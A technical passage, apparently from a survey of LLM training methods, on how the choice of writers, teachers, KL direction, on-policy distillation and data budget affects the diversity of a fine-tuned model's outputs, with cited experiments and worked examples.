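### Human and model writers compared

Very few experiments keep the prompts and the loss fixed and change only the writer. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) come closest in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with human-written responses, and made new versions in which either one Llama model or four different models wrote the responses, all at temperature 0.7 with a 90 percent cutoff. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version for three passes.

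The human responses were more varied in wording, with a diversity score (100 minus Self-BLEU) of 89 against 80 for the models' responses. Length may explain part of that gap, because the models' responses were about three times as long and longer texts have more chances to overlap. The two sources were almost equally varied in meaning, at 0.97 and 0.95 by embedding distance. But these scores measure variety across responses to different prompts, not among responses to the same prompt.

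After fine-tuning, Schaffelder and Gatt used the original Llama models to score the students' answers to new prompts. The table gives the average perplexity, which is higher when the answers are harder for the original model to predict.

| Writer of the responses | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 to 1.27 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 to 1.42 |
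| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

(The ranges cover small, medium and large source models.)

The measure shows how far a student has moved from the original model's usual outputs, so a student that gave everyone the same strange answer would also score high. It therefore doesn't quite support Schaffelder and Gatt's conclusion that several teachers keep the output distribution broad and that people keep it broadest.

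Another problem with comparing one teacher with four is that the single teacher always came from the student's own family. The 8-billion-parameter student trained on its own output, sampled at a low temperature, so its output was bound to become a little more predictable to the original model. When the 70-billion-parameter student learned from the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 1.20 to 1.27, even though there was still only one teacher. Some of the apparent benefit of four teachers may therefore come from including three that weren't Llama models.

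Another of their results is stronger evidence for using several teachers. Students of four models predicted held-out human answers better than students of one model, and the 8-billion-parameter student of four models also beat its original version. A lower loss on human text means a lower forward KL, so these students cover more of what people write. Wording also stayed more varied with four teachers. Variety of meaning changed less, in line with a 2024 finding by Guo and colleagues about models trained repeatedly on their own output.

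Both students had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how much a base model would have lost. The researchers also didn't score repeated answers to the same prompt.

Other experiments have changed how diverse the model-written training text is, but they don't report how diverse the student's outputs are. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Llama student learned from text that a Qwen teacher had written at temperatures of 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25, and the results reported for this test are benchmark scores. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) varied the diversity of model-written training data and how much of the mix that data made up, then reported the student's test loss. I expect training on higher-temperature text to preserve more variety in the student's outputs, but neither experiment shows this.

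No published study appears to compare how base and aligned teachers affect a student's output diversity. An experiment could test this by training copies of one base model on responses that differ only in who wrote them: many people, a base model, an aligned version of that base model, or several unrelated aligned models. Each model would write one set at temperature 0.7 and another at 1, and response lengths would be similar across all sets. The researchers would then draw at least sixteen answers per new prompt from each student and compare the variety among the good ones. Public checkpoints such as Olmo 3's could supply the matched base and aligned teachers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the two Olmo 3 lines but couldn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, and they list direct tests of the training data as future work.

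### When several teachers help

A mixture of teachers is only as varied as the differences between them allow. Let q with subscript m be teacher m's distribution over answers and q̄ the average over M teachers who write equal shares of the data. Then

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D(q_m \,\|\, \bar q)$$

The first term is the teachers' average entropy, and the second is their average KL divergence from the mixture. Suppose one teacher has the narrowed model's proportions and another has the same proportions with piano and ukulele swapped. The mixture gives piano 0.49, ukulele 0.49 and recorder 0.02. Its entropy is 0.78, about twice each teacher's 0.38. If both teachers have the narrowed model's proportions, the second term is zero and the extra teacher adds no entropy. Recorder stays at 2 percent in both cases because each teacher gives it 2 percent.

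So it matters whether aligned models have the same favorites, and on simple questions they mostly do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, where many answers are equally good. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. When models avoided the favorite, they often agreed on the runner-up. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments named other than ketchup.

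Parikh also compared the models with people, using older surveys in which American students listed members of a category. For each of 14 categories, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer and each person's first response. The models' answers were equivalent to 2.2 distinct answers per category, and the people's to 8.9. The tasks differed, since the people were listing as many examples as they could. Still, on questions like these, responses from even a hundred aligned teachers may be much less varied than responses from a hundred people.

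*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found a similar gap in longer writing. The leading models' feedback on essays and newly written math problems was 66 percent more homogeneous than human work, as measured by Self-BLEU, even when the models were prompted for diversity.

The advantage of human-written responses comes from having many writers. One person who answered all 1,000 parents might recommend piano every time, so a dataset written by three busy contractors could be less varied than readers would expect from human-written data.

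How a developer divides prompts among teachers also matters. If one teacher answers every music question and another answers every cooking question, the responses on each topic still come from only one teacher. Assigning teachers to prompts at random avoids this.

### Whether shared teachers make models alike

If many developers train on text from the same few assistants, their models should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average embedding similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models shared whole phrases of advertising copy. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic text.

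Those similarity figures are less alarming than they seem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and these have almost nothing in common. The team instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but no one has compared it with the similarity of people's answers to the same prompts.

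Parikh matched single words exactly, which avoids the embedding problem and leaves little doubt that models share favorite answers. The results also suggest a source for these favorites other than shared teachers. For each category, Parikh took the six or so most common answers across all the models and checked how checkpoints from the OLMo family ranked them. The 32-billion-parameter base model already ranked the overall favorite first in 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. After SFT, the figure was still 68 percent, but the favorite's share of the probability among those answers had grown from 0.44 to 0.58. In this case, pretraining seems to have supplied most of the preferences, and SFT made the model produce its favorites more often.

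SFT does seem to have introduced one of Parikh's examples. The same base model never answered "serendipity", the most popular choice across the 105 models, when asked 200 times to pick a word. After SFT, it was the model's most common answer, at 14 percent. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, including 21 times as the output of an invented random-word tool. This suggests that those examples caused the change, but nobody has tested it by removing them and retraining the model.

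Shared teachers alone also don't easily explain how models differ. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. They scaled each measure so that 1 means two models' answers are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are as far apart as randomly paired answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.91, but openings scored 0.12 and closings 0.10. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more repetitive on most measures that changed significantly, yet they grew further apart from one another on 14 of 21 measures.

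Qiu and colleagues also found that these model-specific conventions emerge during SFT. If every model had copied one teacher, they should all share its openings and layouts as well as its ideas, since students readily copy such habits. This is evidence against a single shared teacher, but weaker evidence against shared teachers in general, because developers may edit or mix their data enough to hide a common source.

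Some pairs of models may well share a teacher. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on optional tool calls slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (82.6 versus 81.0 percent). Distillation could produce that result, but the similarity alone can't prove that distillation took place.

I think shared pretraining text explains much of the agreement on content, and SFT and later training strengthen it. Teachers probably contribute too, but nobody has measured how much. Preference training may add to the effect if people's ratings favor familiar answers.

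### Weighing quality against variety

An aligned teacher still has advantages. It writes well at scale, costs less than hired writers, and follows one format and one refusal policy. Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on human responses weakened their student models' refusals of harmful requests and lowered the quality of the answers to those requests. The quality scores may be biased against the human style, because they came from a Llama model that strongly favored model-written summaries over human ones in another of their tests. The weaker refusals are still a practical problem. Training on mixed responses from several large models also made harmful answers more common, so a developer who changes writers should test refusals again.

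But a stronger teacher isn't always better. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model only on a strong teacher's responses could lower its performance, and the largest drop came with a teacher from outside the Qwen family. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends choosing a teacher from the student's own family, which substantially improved a small Gemma model. Using two and a half times as much data added only 0.21 points.

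This advice conflicts with the case for variety, which favors teachers that differ from the student and from one another. A developer can partly avoid the conflict by varying the approach with the type of prompt. For math, code and formatting, where a program can check the answer, one compatible teacher is a sensible default. For stories, advice and contested questions, I would pay for several unrelated teachers and as many human writers as the budget allows, and keep any response that is good enough, not just the top-rated one.

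Replacing all the human text may not be necessary. In *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Liu, Bao and colleagues found that replacing only 5 percent of the original translations with a teacher's could raise a student's score by about 2.4 BLEU. Those students had a special need for simpler data, so the figure won't carry over to chat models, but a partial mix takes little effort to test.

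Choosing better writers also can't prevent a model from losing diversity in later training. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that broader SFT data only slows this loss, since the outputs of both Olmo 3 lines ended up about equally narrow.

### What to record about authorship

Many datasets label their responses "synthetic" or "human" and say little else, which makes it impossible to find the cause of narrowing later. The following details are easy to save at the time and hard to reconstruct:

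| For each response, record | It allows the developer to |
|---|---|
| The exact model and version, or an anonymous code for the person | Count the writers for each kind of prompt |
| Whether a model writer was a base or an aligned model | Separate inherited narrowing from new narrowing |
| System prompt, temperature, cutoff and length limit | Sample the same source again |
| Number of drafts, the grader and the rule for keeping one | Estimate what filtering removed |
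| Any later editing or rewriting, and by whom | Notice a single editor behind many writers |
| Date, and whether human writers could use AI tools | Judge how far to trust the human label |

Peeperkorn and colleagues note that text untouched by language models has become harder to find, so the last row matters more each year. The temperature setting also needs checking. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0 through a service that passes requests on to model providers, 47 of the 105 models showed no drop in variety. A temperature of 1 in a log may therefore be only the setting the developer requested, not the one the model used.

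It is safer to save some repeated samples as well, for example sixteen answers from each model to 200 of the prompts, including the drafts that the filter rejected. Providers withdraw old models, and without saved samples nobody can then measure how narrow the teacher's range of answers was.

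## Choosing what the student learns from the teacher: sampled text, full probabilities or feedback on its own attempts

A student can lose much of the diversity in a teacher's outputs, depending on what it learns from. Ordinary SFT uses only the text the teacher generated. A developer who can run the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigned to words it didn't generate, or have it score text the student generated.

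### Three procedures

In SFT on teacher text, the teacher writes a response to each prompt, and the student trains on it with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Matching full probabilities also starts from stored text, which can come from the teacher or from people. At each position, both models read the same prompt and the same earlier tokens, and each gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. With T for the teacher and θ for the student, the usual loss is the forward KL between their distributions:

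$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This loss gives no extra weight to the token that actually comes next in the text. That token only affects what both models read at later positions.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training.) Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide from an AI company, describes a common version:

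1. The student samples several responses to each prompt.
2. The teacher reads each response once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a reward, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

The average reward at a position is minus the reverse KL, so the procedure minimizes

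$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token, so the student is corrected where it goes wrong. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, when the answer was zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

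### What one sampled answer leaves out

Suppose the teacher answers the instrument question with the careful writers' probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the student starts with the narrowed model's 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. One training step of size 1 changes the student's logits as follows:

| The student learns from | Piano | Ukulele | Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled response, "piano" | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
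| The teacher's full probabilities | −0.40 | +0.22 | +0.18 |

If the teacher gives only one response, it will be "piano" half the time, and training on that response makes a student with low output diversity even less diverse. Averaged over many samples, training on sampled text has the same effect as training on the teacher's full probabilities, which is why Thinking Machines treat them as the same objective, but most datasets have only one response per prompt.

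The difference matters most if the student memorizes its training data, because it then learns only one answer per prompt from sampled text. With full probabilities, the target for every prompt is still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a student that fits it perfectly still learns the alternatives. This holds even if the stored text came from greedy decoding, as long as the developer records the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1.

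However, stored text gives the student the teacher's probabilities only at each point in that text. If a stored response recommends piano, the student learns that ukulele had a probability of 0.3, but it gets no training on what to write after "ukulele". On-policy distillation can provide that training whenever the student itself writes "ukulele". Its rewards in this example are −0.59 for piano, +1.32 for ukulele and +2.30 for recorder, so they also favor the answers the student neglects.

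But this student produces "recorder" only once in fifty tries, and an answer it never produces can't be rewarded. Thinking Machines note that reverse-KL methods select among tokens the student already produces, while SFT can add new ones. On-policy distillation therefore usually follows a round of SFT.

### When the student can't copy the teacher

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise, so they have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher exactly. Zucchet and Linderman also show that the two divergences give nearly the same training steps once the student is close to the teacher. But *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the equivalence assumes enough student capacity and exact optimization, conditions that rarely hold in practice.

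Suppose one parent can't stand the sound of a recorder and another has no room for a piano. The teacher adjusts its answers, but the student is too small to tell the two prompts apart and has to give both parents the same probabilities. The best it can do depends on the loss:

| | Piano | Ukulele | Recorder | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, parent who dislikes recorders | 0.550 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
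| Teacher, parent with no room for a piano | 0.001 | 0.449 | 0.550 | 0.70 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The student trained with forward KL keeps all three answers but gives each parent an unsuitable one 28 percent of the time. The student trained with reverse KL mostly answers ukulele, which suits both parents, and rarely gives the other two answers. The forward-KL student has more entropy than its teacher, but the increase comes from mistakes.

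The forward-KL row fits Zucchet and Linderman's proof that forward KL leaves a fully trained student with at least its teacher's average entropy. The student's excess entropy equals the remaining forward KL, which is 0.37 here. No such rule holds for reverse KL. In their small simulations, reverse KL lowered entropy unless the task was too hard for the student, in which case it raised entropy. In real language models, they saw no average increase in entropy with reverse KL.

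They also tested the choice of KL separately from the choice of which model writes the text. Using math problems, they distilled Qwen3 models of several sizes into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. On-policy text gave slightly higher entropy than teacher text, but the choice of KL had two to three times as much effect. Each setting had only one run, but the direction was the same for every teacher. A developer can therefore keep the benefits of on-policy text and change the KL.

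Early work on language models usually changed the training loss and the source of the training text together. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that a small model can't represent every way a large one might answer, so it should concentrate on the main ones. They used reverse KL on text written mostly by the student, and mixed in the teacher at 20 percent to discourage repetitive phrases that scored well. They reported a negligible loss of diversity.

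Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, made the two choices separate settings in Generalized Knowledge Distillation. On news summaries, switching from forward to reverse KL made the student's output less diverse, as measured by Self-BLEU. This is better evidence about the effect of KL direction because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Losses closer to reverse KL often gave better summaries at temperature 1, but the advantage shrank at lower temperatures. Reverse KL also did much better than forward KL on general instruction data, so choosing forward KL for variety can reduce quality.

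### Entropy and pass@k in on-policy distillation

Later work by Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, looked at where the entropy disappears by comparing an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher with its 1.7-billion-parameter student on competition math. Positions with an entropy of at least 1.0 made up 18.5 percent of the tokens in the teacher's responses but only 6.8 percent in the student's. These positions are often where a solution could go another way.

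One remedy keeps reverse KL and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which is about 15 to 20 percent of tokens. Compared with reverse KL alone, this raised average pass@8 on six math benchmarks by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A simple bonus for high entropy kept entropy about as high, but the student's predictions matched the teacher's less closely at uncertain positions and it usually scored lower, so it evidently matters which alternatives the student keeps.

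Jin and colleagues found that forward KL alone gave slightly higher pass@8 than reverse KL on two benchmarks and lower pass@8 on two others. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), forward KL scored higher than reverse KL at most checkpoints on science questions graded against rubrics, and entropy was higher throughout. However, the forward and reverse versions also estimated the KL differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction.

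On-policy distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves through repeated sampling. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairs of students and teachers in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*. Average accuracy (pass@1) rose in all eight. With the largest number of samples, between 128 and 1,024 depending on the benchmark, pass@k rose in five pairs and fell in the other three, which were all trained on math. The largest drop was from 73.3 to 65.4 percent, and the largest gain, in a coding pair, was from 52.3 to 70.1 percent.

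The falls come from problems the student rarely solved before distillation. Suppose distillation raises the success rate on one problem from 0.50 to 0.80 and lowers it on another from 0.01 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.40, but average pass@100 falls from 0.82 to 0.55. Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can happen partway through training even if the teacher is better than the student on every problem.

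Forward KL may not prevent the loss of diversity. Tests on one teacher-student pair for math compared four variants, including forward KL alone and Jin and colleagues' method. All improved pass@1, but several did worse than the original student at 1,024 samples.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports more favorable results for on-policy distillation. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, it raised pass@64 from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on one year's AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on the next year's. Reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint changed neither score and took ten times as many GPU hours. But each competition set has only 30 problems, so each gain is one extra problem solved.

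*Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports a variant of on-policy distillation that beat the standard method on AIME problems by about 2 points with one sample per problem and by 4 or 5 points with eight to sixteen. On basic Python problems, however, every method and the student before distillation had a pass@16 between 72.9 and 73.8 percent.

The choice of teacher also matters, and Ge and colleagues offer a way to compare two candidates before training. The developer samples answers from the student and computes how much each teacher favors the correct ones over the wrong ones, with weights that depend on the k intended for pass@k. In 148 of 177 comparisons, this method picked the teacher whose student reached the higher pass@k.

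### Self-distillation from a correct demonstration

A developer with no stronger teacher can use the student itself as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version in which the extra information is a correct answer. The student makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks them. For each attempt, the method draws one of the correct attempts at random and puts it in the teacher's prompt as a demonstration. The teacher then scores the student's attempt token by token. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher changes as the student learns.

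Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards attempts according to whether they are correct. One task was to find a path through a graph. Chains of named nodes led out from a starting point, and each chain had its own theme, such as birds or fruit. Some chains reached the target and others were dead ends. In the training graphs, some correct routes were short and others long, so a model could do well by learning only the short, easy ones. They measured semantic diversity as the number of different themes in 64 attempts at the same graph.

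After self-distillation, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did well on its first attempt and beat the GRPO models on larger graphs, but more attempts hardly helped. The self-distilled model also had the lowest semantic diversity, while a version of GRPO with an added reward for diversity had the highest. It failed completely on the hardest test, which cut some of the routes to the target, so a model had to be able to produce several kinds of route.

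The other tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation was better with one attempt and usually worse with sixteen, though the self-distilled Olmo model was still ahead on materials science at sixteen. Pass@16 is also a weak test on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 99 percent chance of finding the right one in sixteen tries. The graph results are better evidence that the model lost useful strategies.

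On the science questions, the self-distilled models had lower pass@16 than the GRPO models but higher next-token entropy, so measuring entropy would not have revealed the problem.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues trace the loss to the demonstrations. A common kind of answer is more likely to become the demonstration, and a teacher that has just read it gives higher scores to attempts that resemble it. An unusual but correct attempt gets less support. For a given prompt and a teacher that stays fixed at the starting model π₀, they derive the best achievable distribution:

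$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}}{Z} \qquad\qquad s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here d is the demonstration, β is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The score s(y) measures how much more likely an answer becomes, on average, once the teacher is given a demonstration. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty uses the reward in place of this score. Equally correct answers get equal rewards, so they keep their original proportions.

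Suppose all three instruments count as correct, the model starts with the careful writers' proportions of 0.5 for piano, 0.3 for ukulele and 0.2 for recorder, and seeing a demonstration quadruples the odds that the teacher gives the same answer. With β = 0, the formula gives piano 0.58, ukulele 0.26 and recorder 0.15. If each result becomes the next teacher, piano reaches 0.93 after four updates. With equal rewards, the best distribution would stay at the starting proportions.

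Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried to increase the students' diversity on the graph task by using more varied demonstrations. They collected several sets of correct paths, each more diverse than the last, from models trained with the diversity reward. The students did well on ordinary graphs, but their semantic diversity stayed low whichever set they learned from, and they still did poorly on the hardest graphs. On the science questions, averaging the feedback from three teachers with different demonstrations didn't raise average pass@16.

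The frequency of common demonstrations can't fully explain this. In the instrument example, showing the teacher each instrument equally often would leave the proportions unchanged. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also suggest that the teacher shares the student's biases and may still assign higher probability to a familiar route after being shown an unusual one. In addition, the teacher scores one token at a time, so they suggest it may not identify an unusual route until later tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. The formula also assumes a fixed teacher, whereas the teacher in the experiments kept changing.

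Zucchet and Linderman found settings that prevent the worst loss of entropy in this kind of self-distillation. On chemistry questions, entropy collapsed with reverse KL or when the teacher always used the student's latest weights. It stayed stable with a loss halfway between forward and reverse KL and a slowly changing teacher. Nicolicioiu and colleagues followed a method with these defaults for their science experiments, so the flat pass@k curves probably appeared even with these settings.

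### What each procedure requires

| Procedure | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | Only the text, so the writer can be a commercial model or a person |
| Full probabilities on stored text | The teacher's probabilities at each position, and the same vocabulary in both models |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher that can score the student's text during training, a shared vocabulary, and a student that already writes usable answers |

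Vocabularies are large, so developers often keep only the most likely tokens at each position. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that forward KL uses the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL uses the student's. When training on stored text, a developer can save the teacher's list once for forward KL. Reverse KL needs fresh scores from the teacher because the student's list changes during training.

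Shortening the list can remove answers the developer wants to keep. If the list keeps only two of the careful writers' answers and the developer rescales their probabilities to sum to one, the target becomes piano 0.625 and ukulele 0.375, with no recorder. Grouping all the other tokens into one extra entry preserves their total probability of 0.2 but loses the information that it belongs to recorder.

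A developer who wants the student to write varied stories or advice does best with an open-weight teacher whose outputs are varied. The best objective is forward KL on the teacher's full probabilities, first on stored text and then, if the budget allows, on text the student writes. This recommendation rests mainly on the mathematics and the summarization results, because most tests of on-policy distillation used problems with checkable answers. If the teacher supplies only text, the developer can sample from it at temperature 1 and collect several responses to some prompts.

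For math and code, on-policy distillation with reverse KL is a reasonable choice when users will take the first answer. If users will sample many answers, the developer should add forward KL at uncertain positions and compare the distilled student's pass@k with the original student's, with k set to the number of samples users will draw. Self-distillation from correct demonstrations is a poor choice when the application depends on several different strategies.

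## Dividing a data budget between more prompts and more responses per prompt

A developer with a budget of N training pairs can collect one response for each of N prompts, or K responses for each of N/K prompts.

More prompts cover more topics and levels of difficulty, and they teach the model which details of a prompt should affect the answer. If every training prompt about musical instruments mentions a seven-year-old, the model can't learn how age should affect its advice and may give a retired adult the same advice. Several responses to one prompt teach the model that more than one answer is right. If different parents' prompts each have only one response, the model can instead learn to link the different answers to differences between the prompts.

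If careful writers answer piano, ukulele and recorder with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that K responses include all three is

$$P_K = 1 - 0.7^K - 0.8^K + 0.2^K + 0.3^K$$

The subtracted terms are the chances that ukulele never appears and that recorder never appears, and the added terms correct for double counting. The chance of missing piano cancels against the chance of missing both of the others. The table also gives the chance that all three instruments appear for the narrow teacher, whose probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the average entropy a student would have if it memorized the careful writers' responses to each prompt.

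| Responses per prompt | Prompts from 2,400 pairs | All three appear, careful writers | All three appear, narrow teacher | Entropy if memorized (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 300 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

A student model that pools answers from similar prompts doesn't need several responses to each prompt. For such a student, 2,400 prompts with one response each contain the same proportions of different answers as 300 prompts with eight responses each, and they cover a wider range of prompts. Extra responses per prompt are therefore most useful where memorization is likely.

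Most of the experiments measure generalization, meaning success on problems unlike the training data. A model can generalize better without giving more varied answers, so these results should be considered separately from those of the few experiments that measure output diversity.

### What more prompts teach

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that prompts need variety. One of its tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt called the moves up, down, left and right. On test prompts with instructions to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, the success rate rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

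To test whether the models could still play, the researchers showed them the new instructions but accepted only the old words as moves. Success then closely tracked success on the original puzzles, which showed that the models could still play but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed.

The researchers then replaced the four move names in each training example with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Models trained this way did much better on unseen instructions and about as well as before on the original ones. Keeping the tuned model close to its base model also helped, though less. The puzzles stayed the same, so a developer can sometimes get the benefit of breadth by rewriting only the instructions. Lin and colleagues measured only success and caution that results may differ for open-ended writing.

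Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared prompts and responses more directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on seven datasets of between 36,000 and 2.2 million pairs, all with responses by DeepSeek-R1. They then fitted average accuracy z on math and coding tests to the number of prompts x and the number of responses per prompt y:

$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

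The fit gave a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, which suggests that prompts matter more. However, it used only seven data points, and in some of the datasets both quantities increased at once. The researchers rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread before fitting, so the coefficients depend on how widely each quantity varied. Doubling the number of prompts or the number of responses per prompt doubles the size of the dataset, so a developer would want to know the gain per doubling, which these coefficients don't give.

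Extra responses still helped. The last dataset had about as many prompts as the one before it but nearly twice as many responses per prompt, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3 to 49.3 percent. The researchers suggest adding responses when new prompts become hard to find.

Training on more responses per prompt doesn't always help. In *QED-Nano* (2026), a small proof-writing model scored higher after SFT on 4,300 correct solutions to different problems than after SFT on the full 7,500 pairs. But the smaller set was also filtered more strictly for correctness, so the filtering may explain the gain.

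### Several solutions to one math problem

Yuan and colleagues improved language models' mathematical reasoning in 2023 by adding distinct correct solutions to each training problem, according to a later account by Zhang, Wu and Li. Their datasets grew as they became more varied, so the gain could have come from either the size or the variety.

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, kept the budget fixed at 300 pairs and measured output diversity as well as accuracy. To compare two solutions, a language model first summarizes each in three to five steps. If the shorter summary has steps a₁ to a_m, their distance is

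$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_j \big(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\big)$$

where b_j is a step of the longer summary and the cosine compares the steps' embeddings. The distance stays low if one solution is just a more detailed version of the other.

They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and tested it on hard competition problems. The table's two diversity scores cover correct answers to problems the model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts. The wording score is 100 minus Self-BLEU, and the method score is the average distance D on a scale from 0 to 100.

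| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Wording | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one solution each | 49.3 | 77.4 | 35.3 | 15.2 |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1 | 77.2 | 32.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 problems and three solutions each, selected for distance | 52.6 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 15.8 |

Training on three random solutions per problem did not improve pass@16 over training on one. Selecting the problems helped more than selecting the solutions. Pass@16 was 78.4 when the problems were selected and the solutions were random, and 77.4 when the problems were random and the solutions were selected. Many problems have only one common approach. Of 1,600 candidate problems with at least ten usable solutions each, 58 percent had solutions that all followed essentially the same strategy.

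With selected data, two solutions per problem gave a pass@16 of 78.0, four gave 79.1 and five gave 78.5. These differences are small, since two points on the 134-problem test amount to fewer than three problems. The effect on variety depended on difficulty. On problems that the models solved at least 13 times out of 16, the selected data led to less varied methods than one random solution per problem did (12.6 against 13.3). Ju and colleagues regard this as sensible convergence on easy problems, but a user who wants to see alternative methods would count it as a loss.

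Much larger datasets also benefit from more responses. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. Reinforcement learning trained a Qwen model on eight attempts per math problem, while SFT usually got one correct response. The researchers therefore built larger SFT sets from the same pool of problems:

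| What the SFT data matched in the reinforcement learning run | Pairs | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, with one correct response each | About 15,000 | Well below reinforcement learning |
| The number of correct responses for each prompt | About 39,000 | Slightly below reinforcement learning |
| The number of all responses for each prompt, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | Comparable to reinforcement learning |

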